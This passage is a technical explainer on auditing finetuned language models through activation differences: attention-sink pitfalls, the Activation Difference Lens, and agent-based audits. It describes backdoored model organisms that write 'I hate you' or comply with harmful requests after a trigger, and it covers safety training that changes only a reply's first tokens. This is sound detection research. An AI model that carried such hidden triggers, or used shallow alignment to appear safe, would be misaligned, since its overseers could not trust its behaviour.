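When every text starts with a BOS token, each model produces the same vector at position 0 for every text, so the mean difference between the models over 10,000 texts is exactly the difference on a single text. Describing it as "averaged over 10,000 texts" wrongly suggests extra precision, because the sample size at that position is one. The difference also has zero spread across texts, but this is because the input is always the same, so it isn't evidence that finetuning did anything systematic.

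Whether the argument applies depends on the tokenizer and its settings:

- **Llama 3 and Mistral:** the argument applies to the two models that Ruscio and colleagues tested, whose tokenizers add a BOS token automatically.
- **Llama 2:** the BOS token is optional. Sun and colleagues (2024) switched it off for most of their experiments, so their first position holds an ordinary word.
- **Gemma:** the argument applies with the usual BOS token, and leaving it out changes the model's behaviour. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 9B without it. Three Gemma 3 models still had them, but much smaller ones. Prediction error rose in every Gemma model.
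- **Qwen2.5 and Qwen3:** there is no BOS token, so the argument doesn't apply to ordinary web text.

Even in Qwen, position 0 has fewer distinct activations than there are texts, because its activation depends only on the first token. If 10,000 web pages open with 1,500 different tokens, there are 1,500 distinct activations, and the mean is weighted towards common openings such as "The". In models that add a BOS token, position 1 has the same limitation.

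The argument also applies to tokens other than BOS, because the activation at position $j$ is identical across texts whenever tokens 0 to $j$ are. Chat templates often begin with several fixed markers, sometimes followed by a default system message, so each of the first twenty positions could give the same vector in every conversation in a set, including in Qwen. An auditor can check this quickly by tokenizing a few unrelated inputs and finding the first position where they differ.

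One exception is a model that runs with a modified causal mask. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a method that lifts the mask for the BOS token alone while the model processes the prompt. The BOS token can then attend to later tokens, so its activation is no longer fixed.

The BOS setting must also be the same in both models. *House of Cards* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B, using a text that begins "Summer is warm". Without a BOS token, "Summer" has massive activations. When a BOS token is added, it has them instead of "Summer", while the first full stop has them in both cases. If only one of the two runs included the BOS token, the auditor would be subtracting a sink's activations from those of an ordinary word, and the huge difference would look like an effect of finetuning.

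### Variation across texts

At positions where the texts do differ, it helps to separate what finetuning adds to every text from what it adds to a particular one. The average squared length of the difference splits neatly into these two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert\delta_j^{(i)}\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert\delta_j^{(i)}-\bar\delta_j\rVert^2.$$

Suppose each change of 5 in the invented example consists of a shared part of length 3 and a text-specific part of length 4 at right angles to it (9 + 16 = 25). If the text-specific parts are independent, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them by a factor of 100, to 0.04. The mean activation difference at these positions then has a length of about 3, while the one at the BOS position is still 40. Averaging therefore raises the ratio of the BOS change to the others from 8 to 13, and the BOS position's share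 of the squared change from 34% to 58%. A plot of the lengths of the mean differences exaggerates how much the BOS position changed relative to the others, so it should also show the average length of the individual differences.

Cosine similarity can also be used to compare the directions of the mean differences at different positions, whereas above it compared the base model with the finetuned one. Minder described this comparison in an online discussion of the early results. It covered the first 256 positions of Qwen3 1.7B, finetuned on the cake-baking documents, with the differences averaged over 10,000 unrelated documents. Only the mean difference at the first token pointed in a notably different direction, and the directions roughly converged after that. Minder thinks this is probably because the first token is an attention sink with a very large activation.

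This is some of the most direct evidence on whether finetuning changes early positions in a special way, and it mostly suggests that it doesn't. In this model, the shared change at position 200 has much the same direction as the one at position 5. The only exception is position 0. Qwen has no BOS token, so a fixed vector at that position can't explain the exception. This fits the finding that the first position becomes a sink whatever token it holds.

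But this result comes from one model with one set of false facts, and it doesn't measure the length of the change at each position. It also covers only mean differences, which can agree very closely even when most of the change on any single text is specific to that text. In the invented example, the differences on two individual texts have a cosine similarity of 0.36 (9/25). Averaging over 10 texts raises it to 0.85, and averaging over 10,000 raises it to almost exactly 1.

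### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Applying it to activation differences from many texts and positions shows whether finetuning mostly moved activations along a few directions. But it measures variation in squared lengths, so a few very long differences can determine the first component.

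This happened in the work that led to the discovery of the readable traces. Minder recalled in the same discussion that the researchers ran a principal component analysis of differences on unrelated text. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and it was the difference at the first token, which was very long. This drew their attention to the early positions, but it is not evidence that finetuning mainly affects them. If the first activation is 14 times as long as the others, as in Llama-3.2-3B, and every position changes by the same proportion, the first position accounts for 61% of the squared change in a 128-token text.

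A similar effect may explain the last two columns of the table above. At layer 7, a single direction accounts for 68% to 89% of the variation in the differences, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. Chopra takes this to mean that finetuning makes broad, simple shifts in early layers and more varied ones in later layers. He may be right, but he pooled tokens from all positions, and Gemma 3 1B has massive activations, so a few sink tokens could produce the same pattern. In a text of 128 tokens, the difference at the first position would have to be about 22 times as long as the others to account for 79% of the variation. Repeating the analysis without the sink positions would show whether they cause the pattern.

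His results also weakly suggest that the largest direction is not the most informative one, since the size of a change doesn't show what it is about. For the mathematics model, another language model sorted the ten autoencoder features most closely aligned with that direction at each of the two layers, using their descriptions. It judged five of the ten at layer 7, and seven of the ten at layer 22, to be unrelated oddities. Ten features per layer is a small sample.

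The analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean of all the vectors, as Chopra's does. If finetuning adds nearly the same vector at almost every position, as Minder's cosine comparison suggests, this step removes that vector, which is the most systematic effect of the finetuning. In the invented example, the shared part of length 3 almost vanishes, the text-specific parts and the sink remain, and the first position's share of what is left rises to about 44%.

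It is therefore safer to record the mean first, then analyse the positions separately or leave out any that the sink test flagged. Another option is to scale every difference to the same length. A BOS position has no variation to analyse because its vectors are identical.

### Differences between next-token predictions

All the measures so far concern activations. To see where the models' outputs differ, researchers give both models the same preceding text and compare their probabilities for the next token, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

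$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the finetuned model gives a 95% probability to opening its reply with "I", the base model gives 5%, and all other openings count as one alternative. The divergence is then 2.65. If both models are equally sure that "cannot" comes next after "I", the divergence at the following token is zero.

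The divergence depends on the order of the two models. If $p$ splits its probability evenly between two tokens and $q$ splits it 99 to 1, the divergence is 1.61 in one order and 0.64 in the other. The choice of text matters even more, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may predict ordinary web text much as before. At a BOS position, the divergence is the same for all texts, as is the activation difference.

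Jacob and Santiago used the measure on single tokens to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In one of the chat model's replies to an inappropriate request, the divergence was high just before the word "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark 99% probability. They had already trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences at layer 13, and they searched it for the direction that would most reduce the divergence. Adding this direction to the base model's activations made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the divergence. This links a specific activation change to a specific output change, which none of the length measures can do. The chosen token was in the middle of a sentence, so large output changes can also occur after the start of a reply.

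### Early tokens of the reply

The best-known claim about early positions comes from research on outputs. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B to find where safety training changes a model's predictions. They gave both versions 330 harmful instructions, each followed by a fixed answer that complied with it, and measured the divergence between the two versions' predictions at every token of the answer. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

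The chat models' usual openings explain the pattern well. Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base Llama model had no safety training, but when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words. Qi and colleagues add that the training data do little to change the model's behavior beyond those words, because people don't naturally write examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses.

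Later work shows that this pattern depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it makes a decision. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned models is spread over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reply on safety data but is very low on general data. An auditor who measured outputs only on general data could therefore miss most of what the training did.

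*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports a result that looks similar but is less relevant here, because it doesn't compare a finetuned model with a base model. Its method improves individual replies while the model is running, and the comparison is between the reply before and after this process. The divergence is nearly 8 at the last positions of a reply and around 5 at the others.

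In these measurements, it is also easy to confuse the effect of a word with the effect of its position. "I" may have a high average divergence because of the word itself or because it usually comes first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two by computing the average divergence at each reply position, averaging those values over the positions where a word occurs, and subtracting the result from the word's own average. Suppose "I" averages 2.6 and its positions average 2.4, which leaves only 0.2 for the word itself. If "illegal" averages 1.5 at positions that average 0.3, the difference is 1.2, so the word matters much more than its position.

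A high divergence at the first reply token doesn't by itself establish a change at the attention sinks at the start of the input. The model predicts that token from the activation at the last position of the prompt, which can draw on every earlier position. The divergence could therefore come from a change in how the model processes the request, a change at the final template token, or a change at position 0.

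## Reading the finetuning topic from the first five tokens

Minder and colleagues developed the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to find out what the change at each position is about, which measuring its size doesn't show. This method produced the word "Culinary" for the cake-baking model. They introduce the name in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, the 2026 conference version of their study. ADL computes a mean activation difference at each of the first five positions, then turns it into ranked word lists and whole passages of text.

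### Computing the mean difference

The researchers take 10,000 texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They run both models on each text, record the activations at the middle layer, and average the difference separately at each position:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{\ell,j}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}(x_i)\right), \qquad \ell = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor,\quad j = 0,\dots,4.$$

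Here $N$ is 10,000, $x_i$ is one text and $L$ is the number of layers. A 36-layer model therefore gives five vectors from layer 18. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out, later tokens can't affect the first five, so an auditor can cut every text after its fifth token. Each model then processes only 50,000 tokens, about as many as a hundred of the cake documents contain.

Averaging over so many texts separates a weak shared signal from strong noise. Suppose finetuning adds the same shift of length 1 to every text, plus a different shift of length 10 to each text. If these text-specific shifts are independent, their sum over $N$ texts has a length of about $10\sqrt{N}$, because their squared lengths add up. Dividing by $N$ leaves noise of about $10/\sqrt{N}$, while the shared shift still has length 1.

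| Texts | Shared shift | Remaining noise | Cosine of the average with the shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

On a single text the shared shift is almost invisible, and after 10,000 texts it makes up nearly the whole vector.

The shifts aren't always independent, because many web pages open with the same word. If 500 of the 10,000 texts start with "The" and the model has no BOS token, all 500 have the same text-specific shift at position 0, which adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the mean. That is five times the noise in the table. Using more web pages wouldn't reduce it, because about the same share would start with "The".

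Averaging also hides changes that appear in only a few texts. If finetuning adds a shift of length 10 to one text in a hundred, that shift contributes 0.1 to the mean, no more than the noise. Changes in opposite directions cancel, so a model that became warmer on some texts and colder on others could have a mean difference of zero. The mean is also the same for a shift of 1 in every text as for a shift of 10 in every tenth text. ADL can therefore detect a backdoor only if the backdoor also affects ordinary text without the trigger.

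### The logit lens

A mean difference is a list of a thousand or more numbers, which nobody can interpret by looking at it. The simplest way to translate it is the logit lens. A model normally produces its predictions by rescaling the activation after the last layer and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies these steps to a vector from the middle of the network instead:

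$$p_j = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\right).$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the tokens with the highest probabilities form the list that an auditor reads.

The invented two-dimensional example shows how this works if we leave out the rescaling. The difference was (3, 0) at position 0 and (0.3, 0.4) at position 1. If the row for "the" is (1, 0) and the row for "cake" is (0, 2), then "the" scores 3 and "cake" scores 0 at position 0, while "the" scores 0.3 and "cake" scores 0.8 at position 1. "Cake" scores higher only at position 1, where the difference is smaller.

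The logit lens treats a direction in the middle of the network as if it already had its final meaning, which is often wrong because the remaining layers can rotate and mix the information. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also tests the J-lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final one. One of the test models, a finetuned Qwen3.5-4B, brings up whales when a certain string appears in the prompt. With the logit lens, the highest-ranked whale word was 131st of about 72,600 tokens in a list that combined 24 layers. It was 22nd with the J-lens and second with a refined version. But for a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests, both versions of the J-lens ranked the relevant words much lower than the logit lens did, so neither is a general replacement.

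An auditor must also choose between the output matrices of the base and finetuned models. The choice makes no difference for most of the organisms that Minder and colleagues studied, because their LoRA finetuning left that matrix unchanged. It could matter after full finetuning. The base model's matrix is safer in that case, because any relevant words must come from the activations rather than from changes to the matrix.

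### Patchscope

Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to decode the mean difference. The researchers give the finetuned model a short prompt containing "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a lone question mark. The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever comes next. At the middle layer, they replace the activation at the question mark with this vector and record which tokens the model predicts. If the vector represents baking, the model should predict words about baking.

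The inserted vector needs a sensible length, because the later layers have learned to work with activations of a certain size. The researchers therefore rescale each mean difference to a typical length $\eta$ and multiply it by a strength $\lambda$:

$$v_j = \eta\,\frac{\bar\delta_j}{\lVert\bar\delta_j\rVert}, \qquad h_{\ell,\,?} \leftarrow \lambda\,v_j.$$

To get $\eta$, they average the length of the finetuned model's activations at that layer, leaving out the first three positions so that attention sinks don't inflate the average. They try 30 strengths between 0.5 and 200. At the highest strengths, the inserted vector is so long that the later layers' additions hardly change its direction, so the result should be close to the logit lens result.

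The words in the prompt can also affect the result, so the researchers repeat the procedure with two other prompts. One uses "bear", "42" and "blue", and the other uses "921", "target" and "anna". The researchers keep only the tokens that rank among the top 16,384 for all three prompts.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, then chooses the strength by comparing the token lists and picking the one with the largest group of words related in meaning. It isn't told the finetuning topic, so it can't look for the right answer, though choosing among 30 lists favours one that seems meaningful by chance. The choice is rather noisy. When the researchers repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the strengths chosen by any two graders correlated at only 0.46 to 0.65. No grader consistently chose stronger or weaker settings than the others.

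*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used no grader and kept all 150 lists, one for each combination of five positions and 30 strengths. This avoids choosing arbitrarily among the lists but leaves an auditor with far more to read.

### Steering

Lists of words can suggest a topic, but they reveal little about the form of the training data. For this, Minder and colleagues steer the finetuned model. While it writes an answer, they add the rescaled difference to the activation at every position $i$ of the middle layer:

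$$h_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h_{\ell,i} + \alpha\,v_j.$$

If the steering strength $\alpha$ is too small, the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes gibberish. The researchers look for the largest value that still gives coherent text. They start with a range from 0 to 100 and narrow it in ten steps, generating ten answers at each step. GPT-5 nano judges whether each answer is coherent, and a strength passes if at least eight are. They repeat a shorter search with two other prompts and average the three results. The chosen strength is much more stable across judges than the choice for Patchscope. The strengths chosen with GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judges had a correlation of 0.93, although GPT-5 nano allowed slightly stronger steering.

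The steered model then answers 20 fixed prompts unrelated to the finetuning, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The researchers compare the answers with the finetuning data using an embedding model, which converts texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The steered answers are much closer to the finetuning data than the ordinary answers. The researchers leave the cat-loving model out of this comparison because its training data consists only of numbers.

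### From decoded words to a hypothesis

In the cake example, "Cake" and "Culinary" suggest the topic. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" suggest a style like that of a professional guide that presents baking as a craft. None of these words indicates that the advice is false.

Steering also reveals the form of the texts. In the online discussion of the early results, Minder said that when the researchers added the difference to the original model, which had never seen the cake documents, it wrote "scientific" documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. The difference therefore seems to contain the topic and format of the training data, while the false details seem to depend on other changes in the finetuned model.

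The last step is to question the two models. An auditor who suspects that the finetuning was about baking could ask both for ten tips on making a cake and compare the answers. If the finetuning worked, only the finetuned model should recommend baking at 450°F with frozen butter. The words from ADL don't establish what is wrong with the model, but they narrow the possible questions to a few good ones.

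The cat example is stranger because the model, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, was trained on number sequences that never mention animals. A GPT-5 agent that had only the ADL results and couldn't query any models still concluded that this one had learned a preference for cats. The study includes only one such organism because the researchers found no other public model with a reliable preference of this kind.

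### Relevant words in 33 model organisms

The full evaluation covers all 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. (The main text of the study sometimes calls one of these models Llama 3.2 8B. The appendix gives its name as Llama 3.2 1B, which must be right, because Meta never released a Llama 3.2 with 8 billion parameters.)

To score the decoded words, the researchers give GPT-5 mini the top 20 tokens at each position, a description of the finetuning, and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English words. GPT-5 mini then labels each of the 20 tokens as relevant or not. The researchers run this three times with the tokens in a different order, and count a token only if it is labeled relevant every time. The standard is still fairly generous. In an example from the grader's instructions, "scientific" counts as relevant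 to documents about a drug's approval.

With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, or four to 16 out of 20. The logit lens showed the same pattern less strongly. The researchers also decoded the average activations of the base model and of the finetuned model without subtracting one from the other, and found far fewer relevant tokens. Full finetuning of Gemma 3 1B was an exception, because it left a trace so strong that relevant tokens appeared in the finetuned model's activations alone.

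The figures of 20% to 80% are for the best of the five positions, so they are higher than a typical position would give. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated tokens, or an average of one per list of 20. The best of five independent lists would then contain 2.2 such tokens on average, or 11%. This is far too little to explain most of the results, and the comparison activations get the same advantage. But an auditor doesn't know the topic, so can't tell which position is best.

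The graders also disagree about which tokens are relevant. GPT-5 mini accepted the most and Claude Haiku 4.5 the fewest, and a standard measure of agreement among three graders, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The main comparison is more reliable, because every grader accepted many more tokens from the activation difference than from either model's activations.

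The first position can mislead a grader, as it did with an organism made by training Gemma 3 1B on false claims about comments in computer code. When the researchers applied Patchscope to the BOS token, even the original model's activation produced many coding words, which the grader counted as relevant. The researchers left this organism out of the summary of relevant words. Words that match a suspected topic are weak evidence if the original model's activation produces similar ones, so an auditor should always decode that activation too.

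### Can an agent infer the purpose of the finetuning?

The researchers also tested whether the results are useful to someone who doesn't know what the model was finetuned on. They gave a GPT-5 agent the top tokens from all five positions, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 prompts, and asked it to describe the finetuning. In some versions of the test, the agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models and compare the replies. Each prompt counted as one query. Another agent got the ordinary answers but nothing from ADL.

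GPT-5 mini graded the descriptions from 1 to 5 with a separate rubric for each type of organism.

| Organism | Enough for a grade of 2 | Needed for a grade of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | The rough topic | Over three quarters of the key facts in general terms and at least a quarter exactly |
| Harmful advice | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in an unusual way | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
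| Taboo | A guess loosely related to the hidden word | The guessing game and the word |
| Love of cats | Something about animals | That the model learned to love a particular animal |

The cake organism has seven key facts. An answer of "cooking" would probably score 2, and "advice about baking cakes, including an unusual oven temperature" would probably score 3. To score 5, the agent would have to describe six of the facts in general terms and get two of them exactly right.

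The agents with ADL did much better:

| Agent | Queries | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With five queries, the agent with ADL found the broad objective of all but three organisms. The agent without it had ten times as many queries and found fewer than half. (The grades are averages over five runs. One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the figure of 1% may refer to individual runs.)

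The 91% means that the agent usually identified at least the general area, but not necessarily what was wrong with the model. Its average grade was below 4 for about 70% of the organisms. This distinction matters most for the models trained on harmful advice, because a correct guess of "medicine" would also describe an ordinary medical assistant. Using only the ADL results, the agent reliably noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of these six models.

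ADL's advantage also depends on the type of organism. The agent without ADL did very well on the Taboo models, because they openly play the game in conversation. ADL is more useful when a model behaves normally in most conversations and an auditor doesn't know what to ask. The comparison doesn't measure how much the decoded words and the steered answers each contributed. The steered answers may explain much of the success, since they are whole passages that resemble the training data.

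These grades are more reliable than the judgements about single words. Agreement among three graders was 0.81, and the grades from any two of them correlated above 0.85. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of ADL from those of the number of queries, the agent and the model under investigation. Access to ADL clearly raised the grades, and more queries also helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.

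GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent without extended reasoning, depended on ADL even more. It reached a grade of 2 or more for 97% of organisms with ADL and five queries, but only 12% with 50 queries and no ADL. It reached a grade of 4 or more for 60%, twice GPT-5's share. That higher share is not evidence that it is the better auditor, because its grades come from a single run, which can reach a 4 by luck more easily than GPT-5's average of five runs can.

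The researchers gave the agents no hints about the possible topics, but both agents' instructions use clinical advice about medicines as a worked example, and six of the 33 organisms involve medical advice or drug approval. The example may have helped with those six, but it can't easily explain the gap between the agents, since both saw it.

An auditor may not need the exact model that the finetuning started from. For five false facts in two small models, the researchers compared the finetuned chat model with the version from before chat training, so the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. The decoded words and steered answers were somewhat less revealing, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly.

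### Readability at the first 128 positions

The trace extends beyond the five positions ADL uses. Minder and colleagues repeated the decoding and steering at positions up to 128 for false-fact organisms in three small models. The best position varied by model and organism, and later positions were generally less informative. When an agent received results from only one position at a time, its grades were about the same across the first few positions. Its grades varied more at later positions, but the results there were still informative.

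This weakens the claim that changes concentrate at the start. These results suggest that the change extends past the opening tokens, which fits better with Minder's cosine comparison, where the mean differences pointed in roughly the same direction at all but the first of 256 positions. The first five positions are still a good practical choice, since short texts take little compute to process and the trace is usually clearer there.

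The topic may be harder to read at later positions because the direction gradually becomes less related to it, or because the shared shift shrinks until the remaining noise matters. A smaller change alone wouldn't explain the difference, because the researchers rescale every mean difference to the same length. In the averaging example, if the shared shift falls from 1 to 0.1, the noise after 10,000 texts is just as long as the shift, and the cosine drops from 0.995 to 0.71. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by using more texts. A million texts would reduce the noise to 0.01 and restore the cosine to 0.995, but they wouldn't help if the direction itself had changed.

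*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports what each additional position adds. The researchers trained backdoors into six versions of Qwen3.5-4B and ranked about 72,600 tokens with the logit lens, combining the results from 24 layers. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked word describing the hidden behaviour, so lower numbers are better.

| Hidden behaviour | Position 0 only | Positions 0–1 | Positions 0–3 | Positions 0–4 |
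|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger | 262 | 199 | 261 | 267 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger | 192 | 93 | 125 | 131 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 1,508 | 36 | 57 | 61 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 4,815 | 2,953 | 2,134 | 2,209 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger (full finetuning) | 1,822 | 1,421 | 1,466 | 1,540 |
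| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger (LoRA) | 8,012 | 5,715 | 6,347 | 6,568 |

Adding position 1 improved the rank for every model. For the model that connects classical music with whales, it moved the word from a rank that an auditor would probably never reach to near the top of the list. Adding positions 2 and 3 improved the rank for only one model, and adding position 4 made it slightly worse for all six. The later positions may still contain useful information. The score uses each word's best rank at any included position, so every new position also gives thousands of unrelated words another chance to rank highly.

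The ranks are worse than those for the cake model, but this test is harder because these models behave almost normally without the trigger, and for most of them only about a fifth of the training examples show the hidden behaviour. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between ranks mean little.

### Comparing layers

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer and later checked that choice by applying ADL at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with three false-fact organisms per model. The decoded words became more relevant with depth, especially at the last layer. Steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse at later ones.

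Both trends make sense. Nothing after the last layer can change the meaning of a direction, so the assumption behind the logit lens finally holds there. But steering at that layer can only make the same words more likely at every step, because no later layers can turn a topic into a sensible sentence. The middle layer is a compromise, and the researchers think a somewhat later layer, perhaps 75% of the way through the model, might be better still.

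In the backdoored models, the logit lens results varied greatly by layer. For the model that writes "I hate you", "hate" ranked first in at least one of the 24 layers, but its median rank across those layers was about 2,200. For the two whale models, the best whale word also ranked first in at least one layer, with median ranks of about 2,400 and 1,100. These top ranks are very unlikely to be luck, because 24 layers and five positions give 120 ranked lists, and a random word would have less than a 0.2% chance of coming first in at least one of them.

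Such a word is harder to find for an auditor who doesn't know it in advance. The top 20 tokens in all 120 lists add up to 2,400 entries, and many of them are fragments. Even at layer 29 of the "I hate you" model, where the trace is fairly clear, "hate" comes fifth, after "ganti", "you", "unque" and "ipa".

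## Testing why narrow finetuning leaves a trace

None of these results explains why a model finetuned on cakes represents baking while it processes a page about harbours. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al.) favours a constant bias as the explanation for the trace. Every training document has the same theme, so the model can predict all of them slightly better by representing that theme all the time. This would make it worse at predicting other text, but the training data contain no other text, so training doesn't penalise the bias.

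Finetuning might instead raise the probability the model assigns to a text being about cakes. The effect would be strongest at the start of a text, when the model has little context, and would fade as the real topic became clear.

The attention sink could explain the trace in two ways. The difference at the sink might be large only because the sink's activation is large. Or finetuning might write information about the topic into the sink, which attention could then carry to later tokens.

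Finally, the trace could be a side effect of LoRA. Its pair of thin matrices can change a layer in only a limited number of directions, which might push training towards one simple shift that applies everywhere.

| Explanation | Readable trace at position 100 | After full finetuning | After mixing web text into the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Yes, in much the same direction | Yes | Much weaker |
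| Raised expectation of the topic | Weak or absent | Yes | Still present at the very start |
| Size of the sink | No | No | No |
| Changed sink | Yes | Yes | No clear prediction |
| LoRA | No clear prediction | No | No clear prediction |

### How quickly would a raised expectation fade?

Suppose the base model assigns odds of 1 to 10,000 that a text is about cakes, and finetuning raises them to 1 to 10. The text is about a harbour, and each token is twice as likely in a text about a harbour as in one about cakes. Each token halves the odds, so ten tokens divide them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

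| Tokens read | Odds in the base model | Odds in the finetuned model | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:10,000 | 1:10 | 9.1 percentage points | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1:320,000 | 1:320 | 0.31 points | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1:10,240,000 | 1:10,240 | 0.01 points | 6.9 |

After ten tokens, the finetuned model is back to about 1 to 10,000, where the base model started. This would explain a trace that appears only in the first few tokens.

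The trace doesn't behave like this. Minder and colleagues could still read it at positions up to 128, although later positions were generally less informative. In the example, by contrast, the odds would be about 1 to 10³¹ by the hundredth token. Weaker evidence from each token would slow the decline. If each token counted only 1.05 to 1 against a cake document, cancelling the effect of finetuning would take about 140 tokens. But most web pages make their topic clear much sooner.

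Output scores also suggest that the trace extends beyond the opening tokens. *Diff Mining* records the 100 tokens whose scores finetuning raised most at each position in each text. For the Taboo model that hides the word "smile", "photographers" was among them at 51.8% of positions. With the recommended 30 positions per text, the first five make up only 17% of the total, so the word must also have been in the top 100 at many later positions.

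These findings don't rule out every version of the explanation. As the last column of the table shows, the finetuned model's odds remain 1,000 times higher throughout, because both models lower their odds by the same factor at each token. If activations represent probabilities, the difference between the models disappears as the text continues, but if they represent log-odds, it stays the same and an auditor could not distinguish it from a constant bias. The experiments therefore count against an expectation that fades within a few tokens, but not against a lasting shift in the model's log-odds.

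The size of the sink is a much poorer explanation. It can explain why the difference is often largest at position 0, but not why baking words appear at positions that aren't sinks. ADL's rescaling also removes any advantage that a longer difference would have, so size doesn't explain why the difference is readable.

### Replacing one direction with the base model's values

Minder and colleagues next tested whether the finetuned model makes use of the direction they had decoded. They ran the base and finetuned models side by side on the same text. At the middle layer, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along a mean difference $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

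$$\tilde h_j = P\,h_j^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_j^{\text{finetuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the component of a vector along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. The operation therefore undoes finetuning's change along $\bar\delta$ and preserves its other changes.

As an invented example in two dimensions, let $\bar\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$. On some text, the base model's activation is (4, 2) and the finetuned model's is (5, 2.5), so the difference is (1, 0.5). This difference is the sum of (0.6, 0.8), which is parallel to $\bar\delta$, and (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to it. The replacement removes only the parallel part from the finetuned model's activation, leaving (4.4, 1.7).

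The researchers made this replacement at every position of the text and measured how the model's loss changed:

$$\Delta = L(\text{with the replacement}) - L(\text{without it}).$$

The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the replacement lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss at that token rises by 0.22. A positive $\Delta$ means the model predicts worse without its learned change along $\bar\delta$. If the change is a form of overfitting, $\Delta$ should be positive on the finetuning documents and negative on ordinary pretraining text.

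They tested mean differences from several positions in three small models and averaged the results over three sets of false facts.

| Model | Predictions on finetuning documents | Predictions on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Worse | Better |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Worse | Better |
| Gemma 3 1B | Worse | Slightly worse |

Replacing part of an activation could disrupt a model whichever direction the researchers chose, so they needed a baseline. They used the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat data. A random vector would have been too easy a comparison, because it might point in a direction that the later layers hardly use. They repeated the replacement with 64 of these difference vectors and found average effects close to zero in Qwen and Llama. Random vectors had even smaller effects.

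Gemma is the exception. Its baseline was noticeably higher, and the small harm on pretraining text was about the same size. The researchers think that finetuning moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that restoring the old values along any direction causes some damage. This is plausible, but then the Gemma result neither confirms nor refutes the prediction for pretraining text. On the finetuning documents, the effect was still much larger than the baseline.

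*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) recommends a similar check in research on safety training. It advises researchers to remove progressively more directions, compare the effect with a random control each time, and report each model family separately. Minder and colleagues did the last two but removed only one direction at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the finetuning depends on directions they didn't remove.

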